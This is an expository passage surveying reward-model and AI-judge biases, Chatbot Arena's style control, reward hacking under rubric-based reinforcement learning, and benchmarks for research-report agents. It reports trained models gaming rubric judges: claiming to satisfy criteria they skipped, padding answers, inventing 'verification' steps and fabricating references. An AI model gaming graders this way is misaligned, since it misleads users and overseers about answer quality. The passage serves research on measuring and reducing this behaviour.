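All four reward models had trained on the same collection of human votes. When only one of the two answers in a pair contained a list, people had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that learned only the preference for lists would score an answer with a list ln(65.5/34.5) = 0.64 higher than an otherwise equal answer without one. It would therefore rank the answer with the list first in every such pair, even though people had chosen the other answer 34.5% of the time. In the rewritten pairs, the models preferred the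 version with a list 89.5% of the time.

The researchers partly undid this by adding training pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature was labelled as worse. Disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%.

Correcting a reward model's preference for length can also go too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics questions, comparing a wrong answer with a correct one of about 170 words, then with the same correct answer padded to about 480. The padding should make no difference. An older model chose the correct answer much more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected the training data to remove the preference for length, chose it less often when it was padded, so a short wrong answer could beat a long correct one.

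All five models preferred a wrong answer stated flatly to the same wrong answer prefaced by "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". When the hedge came before a correct answer, the models' accuracy dropped by 22.6% on average. Training on such scores rewards a language model for sounding certain whether or not it is.

Fein and colleagues reduced this preference without retraining. A reward model represents each answer as a vector **h** before it computes the score. They averaged these vectors separately for hedged and unhedged answers, then scaled the difference between the two averages to length 1 to get a direction **p**. They replaced **h** with **h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**, which removes the part of **h** along **p**. Afterwards the models tended to favour the hedged version when their own ranking of the answers was wrong and the unhedged version when it was right. The method also worked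 for length, but not for flattery or for reward models' preference for the writing style of particular language models.

### Language models as judges

An AI judge can compare thousands of answers in the time a person needs for one, and it often has enough knowledge to catch errors that crowd workers miss. Its preferences can still be stronger than people's. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and the other in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. A judge that ignored layout would call every pair a tie. The score for each judge is the share of pairs where it preferred markdown minus the share where it preferred prose:

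| Judge | Preference for markdown | Preference for longer answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

On 30 of these pairs, two human annotators preferred markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time and the other four judges between 73% and 97%. With only 30 pairs, the human figure has a margin of error of about 18 points, so it is clearly below 97% but not clearly below 73%. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, and newer models may behave differently. In Wu and Aji's earlier study, GPT-4 leaned towards whichever answer came first, but none of Soumik's five judges did so to any important degree.

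The judges preferred longer answers partly because they were more complete. When Soumik cut answers off so that they were incomplete, all five judges chose the complete version at least 88% of the time. Claude and GPT-4o did so without favoring padded answers, so a judge can distinguish completeness from padding.

Soumik also tried to improve the judges. The best method had the judge reason step by step, mark five criteria and assess each pair twice with the order swapped. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human votes by 11.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 7.5 points, to 71%. However, because the judges were measured against human votes, a judge that learned to repeat the voters' mistakes would also score higher.

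Judges of longer and more technical texts face the same difficulty, and AI reviewers have recommended fabricated scientific papers for acceptance.

### Holding style constant on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which later became LMArena and is now simply Arena, has collected millions of votes since 2023, and companies often advertise their rank on it. Its staff noticed early on that some small models ranked surprisingly high. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called *style control*. It adds terms to the Bradley–Terry formula, so that the probability that model A beats model B becomes

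σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁*z*₁ + γ₂*z*₂ + γ₃*z*₃ + γ₄*z*₄).

The four *z* values compare the two answers' length, number of headings, number of bold phrases and number of lists. The four γ values, which are the same for all models, measure how much each feature affects votes. For length,

*z*₁ = (length of A's answer − length of B's answer)/(sum of both lengths).

Dividing by the combined length makes the difference proportional, so a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 500 and 520 tokens but 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. A program fits all the β and γ values together. It can separate a model's strength from the effect of length because the same models appear in many comparisons, with answers of varying lengths.

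Suppose the false solder answer has 200 tokens, the true one has 10, and γ₁ is 1. The length term is then 190/210 = 0.90, which is most of the false answer's 1.39 lead. Only the remaining 0.48 counts as the model's strength, so the model's lead on the leaderboard shrinks from 241 points to about 84. Terms for headings and lists would shrink it further.

On the real data, length had by far the largest effect. GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. In the hard-prompt category, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place.

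Style control can't adjust scores for factual accuracy, because votes are still the only evidence about quality. Suppose two chatbots both use the layout of the longer solder answer, but one gives 183 °C and the other 217 °C. Every *z* is then zero, and the formula reduces to plain Bradley–Terry. If a fifth of voters know the answer and the rest guess, the accurate chatbot leads by 70 points. If no voter knows the answer, the two chatbots get the same score.

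The correction can also remove credit for some real quality. A worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question longer and often better, and the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length. Li and colleagues give this example, call their analysis observational, and propose randomised trials to measure the effect of length and markdown directly.

### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a Chatbot Arena score of 1417, which put it in second place. The score came from an "experimental chat version" that Meta had tuned for conversation, and which wrote long, chatty answers with many emojis. With style control, this version came fifth. The version that people could download came 32nd when Arena added it later that month.

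Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. Arena also published more than 2,000 of the votes along with the answers. In those votes, people had often chosen an enthusiastic answer over a plainer one that was at least as good.

Style control accounts for three places, but the two versions are 30 places apart. Ranks can exaggerate differences because many models have nearly the same score, and the experimental version may also have been better for reasons unrelated to style. But the formula holds only four features constant, and enthusiasm and emojis are not among them, so a model tuned to use them keeps any votes they bring. In July 2025, the experimental version still ranked ninth in a plain Bradley–Terry ranking that accompanied *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's package of ranking code.

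Arena now lists only models that are generally available to the public, according to its policy in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (last updated in April 2026). Companies can still test unreleased models under code names. Arena's *FAQ* explains that they may try several variants and that Arena publishes a score only for a model that the company decides to release. This lets companies select for whatever voters like. Luck can also raise the published score. If ten equally good variants each had a random error of about 10 points in their ratings, the highest-rated one would, on average, look about 15 points better than it was.

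Arena still uses style control, and publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without it. In May 2026 it extended the method to two other biases, adding a term to the formula for each, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. Some votes now come from people who were already chatting with one model when the site offered them a choice between two. These voters tended to favour the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to.

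Arena has also started to score models as they carry out tasks. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, uses signals such as whether people download the files a model produces and how often they express disapproval. In October it added an Alignment Index, which tracks failures such as unauthorised actions and false claims that a task is finished.

These signals are closer to results than a vote on two texts, but they are still proxies, and some had to be revised within months. One measured how often a model fixed a mistake after the user corrected it. This gave models that made more mistakes more chances to score, and gave no credit to a model that got everything right the first time. Arena changed the formula in September to cover every turn of a conversation that it can judge.

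### The value of a clear layout

Layout helps readers. Somebody repairing a bicycle can find step four faster in a numbered list than in a paragraph, and a table makes it easier to compare six phones. A score that ignored layout would miss part of what people want. The voters who chose the answer with a list 65.5% of the time may often have had a good reason. On list formatting, the reward models of Bharadwaj and colleagues disagreed with people in only about 15% of pairs, the lowest rate for any of the five features.

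The value of layout depends on the question. Soumik's annotators were nearly indifferent to layout when the content was the same, which suggests that its benefit is small for many ordinary questions. A list can also make an argument worse by dropping the words that connect one point to the next.

None of this justifies how often reward models score a well-formatted wrong answer above a correct one, because few readers would accept a factual error in exchange for better formatting. In RM-Bench's hard comparisons, better style led the top-ranked reward model to choose the wrong answer more than half the time.

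A developer could keep the benefit by converting both answers to the same layout before judging which is correct, and scoring the layout separately. Results from RM-Bench suggest how much this could improve accuracy. The same reward model chose the correct answer 74.7% of the time when both answers had the same style, and 46.6% when the wrong one had the better style. It still chose the wrong answer in a quarter of the same-style pairs, so differences in layout don't explain all its errors.

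## Checklists as a training reward

A rubric lets a judge mark each point in an answer separately, such as whether it names the right drug, while a vote between two answers gives only an overall verdict. Developers brought rubrics into reinforcement learning for subjects such as medicine, where few questions have a single correct answer to check against. A question about a persistent cough, for example, can have many good answers.

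Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, set out the method that most later work uses. For each of about 20,000 medical and 20,000 scientific questions, an OpenAI model read a reference answer and wrote a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. The model in training, Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini checked them against the rubric. The reward for an answer was

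*r* = Σ *w*ⱼ*c*ⱼ / Σ *w*ⱼ,

where *w*ⱼ is the weight of criterion *j*, and *c*ⱼ is 1 if the judge considers the criterion satisfied and 0 if not. An essential criterion had a weight of 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. "Pitfalls", which are errors to avoid, had 0.9, and an answer earned the credit by avoiding them. Training made answers that scored above the average of their group of 16 more likely and the others less likely.

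The best results came from a version in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one grade from 1 to 10. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians, models trained this way scored up to 31% higher in relative terms than models trained on a judge's grade without a rubric. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a model that had learned to exploit its biases would do well on the test too. GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, avoids this problem because it has an answer key. The relative gain there was smaller, up to 7%, but it shows that training with rubrics can improve accuracy.

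### The solder answers under a rubric

Suppose a rubric for the solder question has five criteria of equal weight:

| Criterion | Answer A ("183 °C") | Answer B (217 °C, tidy layout) |
|---|---|---|
| Gives a melting temperature | 1 | 1 |
| States the composition | 0 | 1 |
| Explains "eutectic" | 0 | 1 |
| Has headings | 0 | 1 |
| Cites sources | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | **0.2** | **1.0** |

All five are *presence-based criteria*, which an answer satisfies by containing something. B gets full marks although the temperature it gives is wrong and one of its references doesn't exist.

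Changing the first criterion to "gives the melting temperature as 183 °C" does not put A ahead, because B then scores 0.8 and A still scores 0.2. If the temperature is essential, with a weight of 1.0, and the other four criteria are optional, with a weight of 0.3 each, B still wins by 1.2/2.2 = 0.55 to 1.0/2.2 = 0.45. A scores higher only if the correct temperature weighs more than the other four criteria combined.

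A model trained on this reward can increase its reward more by learning to write the other four items, which are easy and similar for every question, than by learning one melting point. A short answer that leaves out useful explanation may still deserve a low score.

### Judges that credit missing content

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much of a rising rubric score comes from better answers. They work at Scale AI, the data company where Gunjal and colleagues developed the method. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical questions and, separately, on 19,806 science questions, using machine-written rubrics from a large collection called RubricHub. For each subject they did one run with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and an otherwise identical run with a strong and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A reference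 panel of three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, marked answers with the same rubrics but played no part in training.

Every 25 training steps, the model answered 300 test questions. The researchers picked out the criteria that the training judge credited this time but had not credited at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members reject:

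exploitation rate = Σ *wNJ* / Σ *wN*.

The sums run over every criterion of every test question. *N* is 1 if the criterion is newly credited and 0 otherwise. *J* is 1 if the whole panel rejects the credit and 0 otherwise. If the model gains ten new credits of equal weight and the whole panel rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

| | Weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) | Strong judge (GPT-OSS-120B) |
|---|---|---|
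| Agreement with panel before training, medicine | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| Agreement with panel before training, science | 75.8% | 92.1% |
| Exploitation rate, medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Exploitation rate, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, the weak judge disagreed with the panel on about one criterion in six before training. By the end of training, the panel rejected about two in three of the criteria that the judge newly credited. As with human raters, training made the answers that mislead the judge more common. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed the same rise of about 25 points in medicine.

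The 65% is the share of new credits that were false, not the share of the whole score. Some of the rise in that rate may be noise, because once a model stops improving, a larger share of its "new" credits will be ones that come and go between checks. But scores on HealthBench, which another model marked with physicians' criteria, showed a similar turn. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200 and then slipped to 27.7%, still above where it started. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

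The researchers sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. In 36% of cases the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some, for example by naming three symptoms where the criterion required an explanation of each. In 35% the judge credited the answer with stating something it only implied. In 29% the judge accepted a related idea or a passage on the same general topic. The proportions were almost the same for both judges, though the weak one made about seven times as many errors.

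In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) tested whether credit depends on content. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it, leaving the general remarks. As the judge, GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini did in 69.8%. In one example, a patient asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The model only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge still marks the criterion as satisfied.

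Models can also learn to claim to have done work they haven't done. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that, as training went on, models increasingly claimed in their answers to satisfy the rubric, even when they left out the derivation or explanation the question called for. The researchers regraded such answers with a judge that had to quote the supporting text for each content criterion.

Judges usually have several weaknesses at once, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore build known biases into a judge and watch when the model starts to exploit them.

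A developer without an expensive panel can use the model's own probabilities as a warning sign. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then compared the probability it gave those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities converge as the model learns to write such answers unprompted. When the weak judge was used for training, they stopped converging or moved apart at about the point where the panel's score peaked, while the weak judge's score kept rising until the end or nearly the end.

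### Higher scores, worse answers

A strong judge removes most of the false credits, but the answers can still get worse. Mahmoud and colleagues showed this by comparing the medical model trained with the strong judge with the untrained model. When the panel used the rubrics, it preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When it judged the same answers without rubrics, it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. It also rated five qualities and the answer as a whole from 1 to 7:

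| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

On the factual scale, a score of 5 means one or two incorrect claims and a score of 3 means three or four, so the typical answer gained roughly one error.

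According to the researchers, this happens because the rubrics mostly reward additions. Of the 12,956 criteria they classified, presence-based ones carried 90.2% of the weight. *Absence-based criteria*, which an answer satisfies by avoiding errors or unwanted content, carried 8.6%. Only 3.6% of the weight required the judge to check whether the answer was correct. A rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but not every way an answer might be wrong.

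Scores rose fastest on the easiest criteria. The share of safety disclaimers (such as advice to see a doctor) that the model supplied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. The share of specific factual statements it supplied, which made up about half of the weight, rose from 21.1% to 33.7%. The share of absence-based criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

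The model did state more of the required facts, so the training taught it something useful, but the other claims it wrote caused problems. For a given question, answers that satisfied more presence-based criteria tended to contain more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the share of claims that were incorrect hardly varied (−0.01). If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 30 claims has three errors, while an answer with 10 claims has one.

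These correlations don't prove that the imbalance in the rubrics caused the decline, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. They did one training run per setting, on open models far smaller than the leading ones, and no doctor rated the answers. The instructions for judging without rubrics also told the panel to rank a long answer with several errors below a short accurate one. This rule is sensible, but it helps the untrained model.

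Other groups have since found the same decline in medicine. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on the same medical rubrics with a different judge. Factual correctness fell from 4.90 to 3.77, and GPT-5.4 preferred the trained model's answers to the untrained model's only 3.1% of the time. In an answer about a cough, the trained model signed off with "Stay well!" and its own name, then started over, and repeated this until it had written several versions. In another answer, it correctly calculated that a force does 2π units of work around a circle. It then added a "verification" step that looks like careful checking but contains the false claim that the force is conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle, but the model kept its original answer.

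The decline depends on the subject and on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) uses two AI judges to compare trained and untrained models without a rubric. In medicine both judges preferred the untrained model, one in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%. In writing both almost always preferred the trained one. In science one judge chose the untrained model 1% of the time and the other chose it 90% of the time, so judging without a rubric doesn't provide a consistent standard either.

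### Criteria that must hold together

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the problem to adding up the credits, because an answer that misses the most important item can make up for it with several unimportant ones. The researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it added 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by 0.9 points, about as much as it changed when they only rephrased an answer.

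Training raised the score of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters on HealthBench's detailed criteria from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on a separate set of criteria agreed by physicians fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The physicians' criteria measure whether the answer gets the main decision right for the patient. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

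*ProRubric* proposes sorting the criteria into two to five groups and giving credit for a group only if the answer meets every criterion in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the credit. Suppose a third solder answer gives 183 °C, the composition and the meaning of "eutectic" in three plain sentences. With the corrected temperature criterion, adding the criteria separately gives this answer 0.6 and B 0.8. If the three factual criteria form one group and the two format criteria another, the plain answer still scores 0.6, but B drops to 0.4. The bare "183 °C" scores zero because it completes neither group.

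Compared with ordinary rubric training, ProRubric raised the score on the detailed criteria from 32.1 to 35.0 and the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 36.8. The untrained model still scored much higher, at 54.1. Just making the answers 42% shorter did not produce similar gains, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

### Leaving out criteria at random

If every criterion counts at every training step, the model is rewarded each time it uses a trick that satisfies one of them. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random share of the criteria at each step and compute the reward from the rest. All 16 answers to a question are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable. The method needs no extra calls to the judge.

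They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested them on separate questions with a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. These are the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model:

| Subject | Criteria left out | Best score during training | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | none | 31.2 | 28.2 |
| Medicine | about 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 |
| Science | none | 67.5 | 50.4 |
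| Science | about 50% | 69.8 | 57.4 |

The best scores with and without dropout are close, so dropout mainly slows the decline after the peak. A developer who stopped training at the peak would get most of the benefit without dropout. The decline is still large with dropout. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria left out, compared with 21.5 without dropout.

The gains in medicine are uncertain because nearly every setting was run only once, except for the 4-billion-parameter model in medicine. With half the criteria left out, one run of that model averaged 26.2, compared with 23.2 with all the criteria included, but a repeat averaged 23.1.

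Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria cover the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore also tried grouping similar criteria and dropping each group as a whole. This raised the late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout can't reward anything missing from the rubric. With the original solder rubric, B gets full marks whichever three of the five criteria are kept. A gets 1/3 if the temperature criterion is one of them and zero if it isn't.

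### Revising the rubric during training

Machine-written rubrics may also contain mistakes. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) describes a question about a treatment for which no trials exist, so the evidence doesn't support any figure. The rubric gave full credit for "0.0%", on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. A model trained on this criterion is rewarded for making up a number. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that remedies applied during training, such as dropout, leave these defects in place, and proposes repairing rubrics before training.

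Fan and Yoon's MetaRubric repairs the checklist during training. After each stage, it gives more weight to the criteria the model fails most often, within limits that stop a minor criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model also rewrites unclear criteria based on the trained model's recent answers. For example, it could change "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". MetaRubric keeps the new wording only if it preserves the original meaning and brings the judge into closer agreement with a reference panel on separate answers.

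The reward is also stricter. For each criterion, the judge separately scores whether the answer satisfies it, whether the answer includes the required content, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Unsupported claims elsewhere in the answer limit the total score. A small language model also takes a multiple-choice test using only the answer, which shows whether the answer contains the facts.

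On PubMedQA, a set of yes, no or maybe questions about biomedical abstracts, MetaRubric's accuracy was 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points higher than that of ordinary training with a fixed rubric, depending on the model. Much of this gain may be due to a weak baseline, though. Three other training algorithms also did much better than the ordinary one, and MetaRubric beat the best of them by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. Fan and Yoon ran each setting once, so a lead that small could be luck.

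The final rubric worked worse than the original when the researchers restarted training with it and kept it fixed. Qwen3-4B then scored 9.0% for accuracy on the hard part of HealthBench, compared with 10.6% after ordinary training with the original rubric and 13.0% with the full method, which revises the rubric during training. Fan and Yoon suggest that the benefit of revision comes from matching the rubric to the errors the model is making at the time. If so, developers would have to repeat the revision for every new model.

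### Penalties for false claims

The standard formula gives zero for both a wrong statement and a missing one, so guessing carries no penalty. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives +1 for correct content, 0 for missing content and −1 for wrong content, and averages over the criteria. It also adds a general item for factual correctness to every rubric.

For the solder question, with the corrected temperature criterion, A gets +1 for the temperature and 0 for the other four criteria, for a score of 0.2. B gets −1 for the temperature and +1 for each of the others, for a score of 0.6. If the judge also finds that one reference is fabricated and scores the reference criterion −1, the two answers tie at 0.2. Adding the general item breaks the tie, with A at 2/6 = 0.33 and B at 0. The penalty works here only if the judge has the correct melting point and looks up the references.

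Zhu and colleagues trained a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters on 5,166 questions. Its score on the hard part of HealthBench rose from 6.3 to 32.7 with ordinary rubric scoring and to 36.4 with the version that included penalties. Results were mixed on tests with answer keys. Accuracy on PubMedQA fell from 76.4% to 64.8% with ordinary rubric scoring and to 71.6% with penalties. On GPQA, accuracy rose from 42.0% to 58.1% with ordinary rubric scoring and to 55.9% with penalties.

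Adding a criterion for correctness is much less effective when the rubric is long. Ryu and colleagues added two general criteria to the medical rubrics, one requiring every claim to be correct and supported and the other requiring every part to be necessary. Factual correctness after training was 3.76 with these criteria and 3.77 without them. Raising the weights of the existing absence-based criteria also helped little, as GPT-5.4 chose the trained model's answers 8.5% of the time instead of 3.1%.

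The RubricHub medical rubrics have about 30 criteria on average, so with equal weights a single criterion for correctness is worth about 3% of the reward. Adding a paragraph that satisfies two more presence-based criteria earns twice that, even if the paragraph contains an error. A yes-or-no criterion also lowers the reward by the same amount for one error as for ten, so mistakes after the first bring no further penalty. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' rubrics have at most 12 items, and each false claim that falls under a criterion lowers the reward.

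Ryu and colleagues brought factual correctness back up to 4.81, almost the untrained level, by rewarding the share of sentences that are both correct and necessary as well as the rubric score. GPT-5.4 then preferred the trained model 68% of the time. The model's answers met slightly fewer of the criteria than with the standard reward (32.5% against 35.7% by weight), but they were less than half as long.

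## Benchmarks that grade research reports

A *research agent* is a program in which a language model searches the web, reads what it finds, decides what to look for next, and then writes a long report with references. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called "deep research". OpenAI's o3 Deep Research made an average of 16 searches per report on the tasks in *DR. BENCH* (2025), a benchmark from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and several universities. People ask for such reports when they don't know a subject well, so they often can't judge the result well.

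Early tests of research agents used questions with short, hard-to-find answers that a program could check against an answer key. But a request to summarise the history of climate negotiations and evaluate the Paris Agreement has no answer key. Two good reports on it might share hardly a sentence, and a careful grader would have to look up dozens of claims in each. Most benchmarks for reports therefore use a rubric and an AI judge, as the medical training runs in the last section did.

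### One rubric for every report

*DR. BENCH* has 214 tasks and publishes the rubric that it applies to every report, whatever the subject. The rubric has 48 yes-or-no items worth 73 points in total. A report gets two points for a clear introduction, body and conclusion, and one for headings and subheadings. The designers name seven areas that the items cover. Taking the items in the order of the list, the points divide like this:

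| Area | Points | Example of an item |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 13 | Summarises key findings in the conclusion |
| Formatting | 7 | Uses lists to present key points |
| Clarity and logic | 11 | Keeps a formal, academic tone |
| Coverage and depth | 11 | Covers all key aspects of the topic |
| Originality | 11 | Offers a unique perspective or framework |
| Citations and sources | 9 | Cites authoritative journals or professional sources |
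| Data and analysis | 11 | Uses charts, tables or visuals |

Structure and formatting together get 20 points, or 27%. Citations and data, the two areas concerned with evidence, also get 20 together, and coverage gets 11. The division is rough, because the structure items include one for coherent arguments and the evidence items include one for citation formatting.

No item in the benchmark grades whether the report's claims are correct. The closest three, worth six points or 8% of the total, cover avoiding fabricated or misleading references, using credible and verifiable data, and not misusing statistics. The judge, GPT-4o, receives only the report and a scoring rule, so it has to decide from the text and its own memory whether a reference is real. People checked about 35% of the judge's scores and agreed with 99.3% of those they checked. That is good evidence that the judge applies the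 items as a person would, but a person who reads only the report can't spot a plausible invented reference either.

A second rubric, which experts wrote separately for each task, covers facts and is worth 30 points. For the climate task, a report gets a point for stating that the 1997 Kyoto Protocol was the first to set legally binding targets for developed countries. Each rubric counts for half of the "quality" score, so that point adds 1.7 percentage points to quality, while the three-part structure adds 1.4. The rubric for a task about adopting a stray cat is looser, and a report can satisfy most of its 30 items by mentioning a topic, such as the long-term cost of keeping a cat. Neither rubric in the quality score deducts points for a false claim that no item covers. For example, a report on solder that gave the melting point as 217 °C would lose points only if an expert had included 183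 °C in the rubric.

The final score is

100 × quality × (1 − drift) × boost.

Drift measures whether the report stays on topic. Experts choose five words that a good report should use and five that suggest a digression. For the climate task, the first group includes "COP21" and the second includes "NATO" and "carbon tax". A program counts each word up to a limit, and the judge rates its relevance. A false sentence about COP21 raises the count as much as a true one.

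The boost depends on how many of the report's links match a list of pages that experts trust. It can raise the score by up to 20%, but the 13 systems tested gained between 0.3% and 3.8%. The boost measures only which pages a report links to, so a report can get it while misreporting what those pages contain.

### Scoring facts separately

Other benchmarks give factual support its own score. The best known is DeepResearch Bench, which Mingxuan Du and colleagues published in 2025 with 100 tasks in Chinese and English. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?*, describe its two scores and use both. The first, called RACE, is for quality. A judge rates a report's comprehensiveness, depth, readability and compliance with instructions, and does the same for a reference report. The score is

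*S*(report)/(*S*(report) + *S*(reference)),

so a report rated level with the reference gets 50%, and one rated 6 against the reference's 8 gets 43%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research wrote the reference reports, and Gemini 2.5 Pro is the judge. Any taste that the judge has for its own company's style therefore goes straight into the score.

For the second score, FACT, a model extracts each statement and its link, then checks whether the linked page supports the statement. The quality of the writing does not affect this score.

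*DEER* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) grades reports on 50 expert topics along seven dimensions, each from 1 to 10. An AI judge grades five of the dimensions using 101 fixed rubric items. For the other two, a program splits the report into claims and checks them against the report's own sources, including claims that rely on a source cited a few sentences earlier. The overall score is the unweighted average of the seven.

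Han and colleagues also tested what makes an AI judge agree with experts, using 45 reports that two specialists had each rated. When the judges gave only an overall impression, their scores had a correlation of 0.63 with the experts' scores. The detailed rubric, a long general checklist, barely raised the correlation, to 0.64. Adding a specialist's notes on what a good report on that particular topic must contain raised it to 0.73. The experts' correlation with each other was 0.81.

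The third benchmark, from *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), tests how agents revise a report after a user comments on it. It scores coverage with task-specific rubrics, presentation with ten yes-or-no questions, and factual support by the share of claims that a cited source backs up.

### When quality and accuracy disagree

Because these benchmarks keep the scores apart, one can see whether the reports that look best are also the best supported. In the first drafts that Chen and colleagues collected for one set of tasks, they were not:

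| System | Presentation | Claims backed by a cited source |
|---|---|---|
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 99.5% | 39.7% |
| DR Tulu | 98.2% | 46.3% |
| OpenAI o4-mini Deep Research | 97.9% | 28.8% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 90.8% | 56.4% |

Sonar had the lowest presentation score and the most supported claims in all three sets of tasks. The other systems all got nearly full marks for presentation, so the score hardly distinguishes them.

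When the researchers told Sonar only to reflect on its report and revise it, its presentation score rose by 4.6 points, but the share of cited claims that their sources supported fell by 55.6 points, from 71.7% to 16.1%. This was mainly because 68% of the revised reports had no citations. The claims may have been no less true, but readers could no longer check them. Support for cited claims also fell when the request was to change only the format. OpenAI's agent carried out 98.5% of such requests, but its share of supported cited claims fell by 19.9 points on the same tasks, while its presentation score barely changed.

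In Han and colleagues' results, the sharpest contrast is between agents that search the web and models that don't:

| System | Structure | Format and style | Support for claims | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, no web search | 7.20 | 8.02 | 2.11 | 5.89 |
| GPT-5.2 with web search | 7.13 | 7.94 | 5.57 | 6.62 |
| OpenAI deep research | 6.49 | 7.51 | 6.97 | 6.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 6.53 | 7.41 | 5.90 | 6.42 |
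| Qwen3-235B deep research | 5.12 | 7.05 | 6.44 | 6.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 deep research | 5.89 | 7.17 | 5.96 | 5.98 |

Of the 16 systems tested, GPT-5.2 without web search scored highest on structure and second on format, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro without search. Its support score was very low, as expected for a model that can't look anything up, though this doesn't prove that its claims are false. Even so, its overall score was only 0.09 below that of a Claude research agent whose claims had far better support. Among the five research agents (WebThinker is not in the table), the Gemini agent ranked first for structure and last for support.

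The two DeepResearch Bench scores also diverge. Zhang and colleagues report both for ten entries on a harder version of the tasks. Gemini and o3 Deep Research take the top two places on each score, but in opposite orders. Perplexity's agent scored 41.6 for quality and the open system MiroThinker scored 33.5, but Perplexity's links supported its statements only 5.3% of the time, compared with 41.6% for MiroThinker. The rank correlation between the two scores, where 1 would mean the same order, is 0.32 across all ten entries and −0.31 without Gemini and o3. Eight entries are too few to show that better writing goes with worse support, but these results give no reason to use the quality score as a guide to accuracy.

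### Invented rigour

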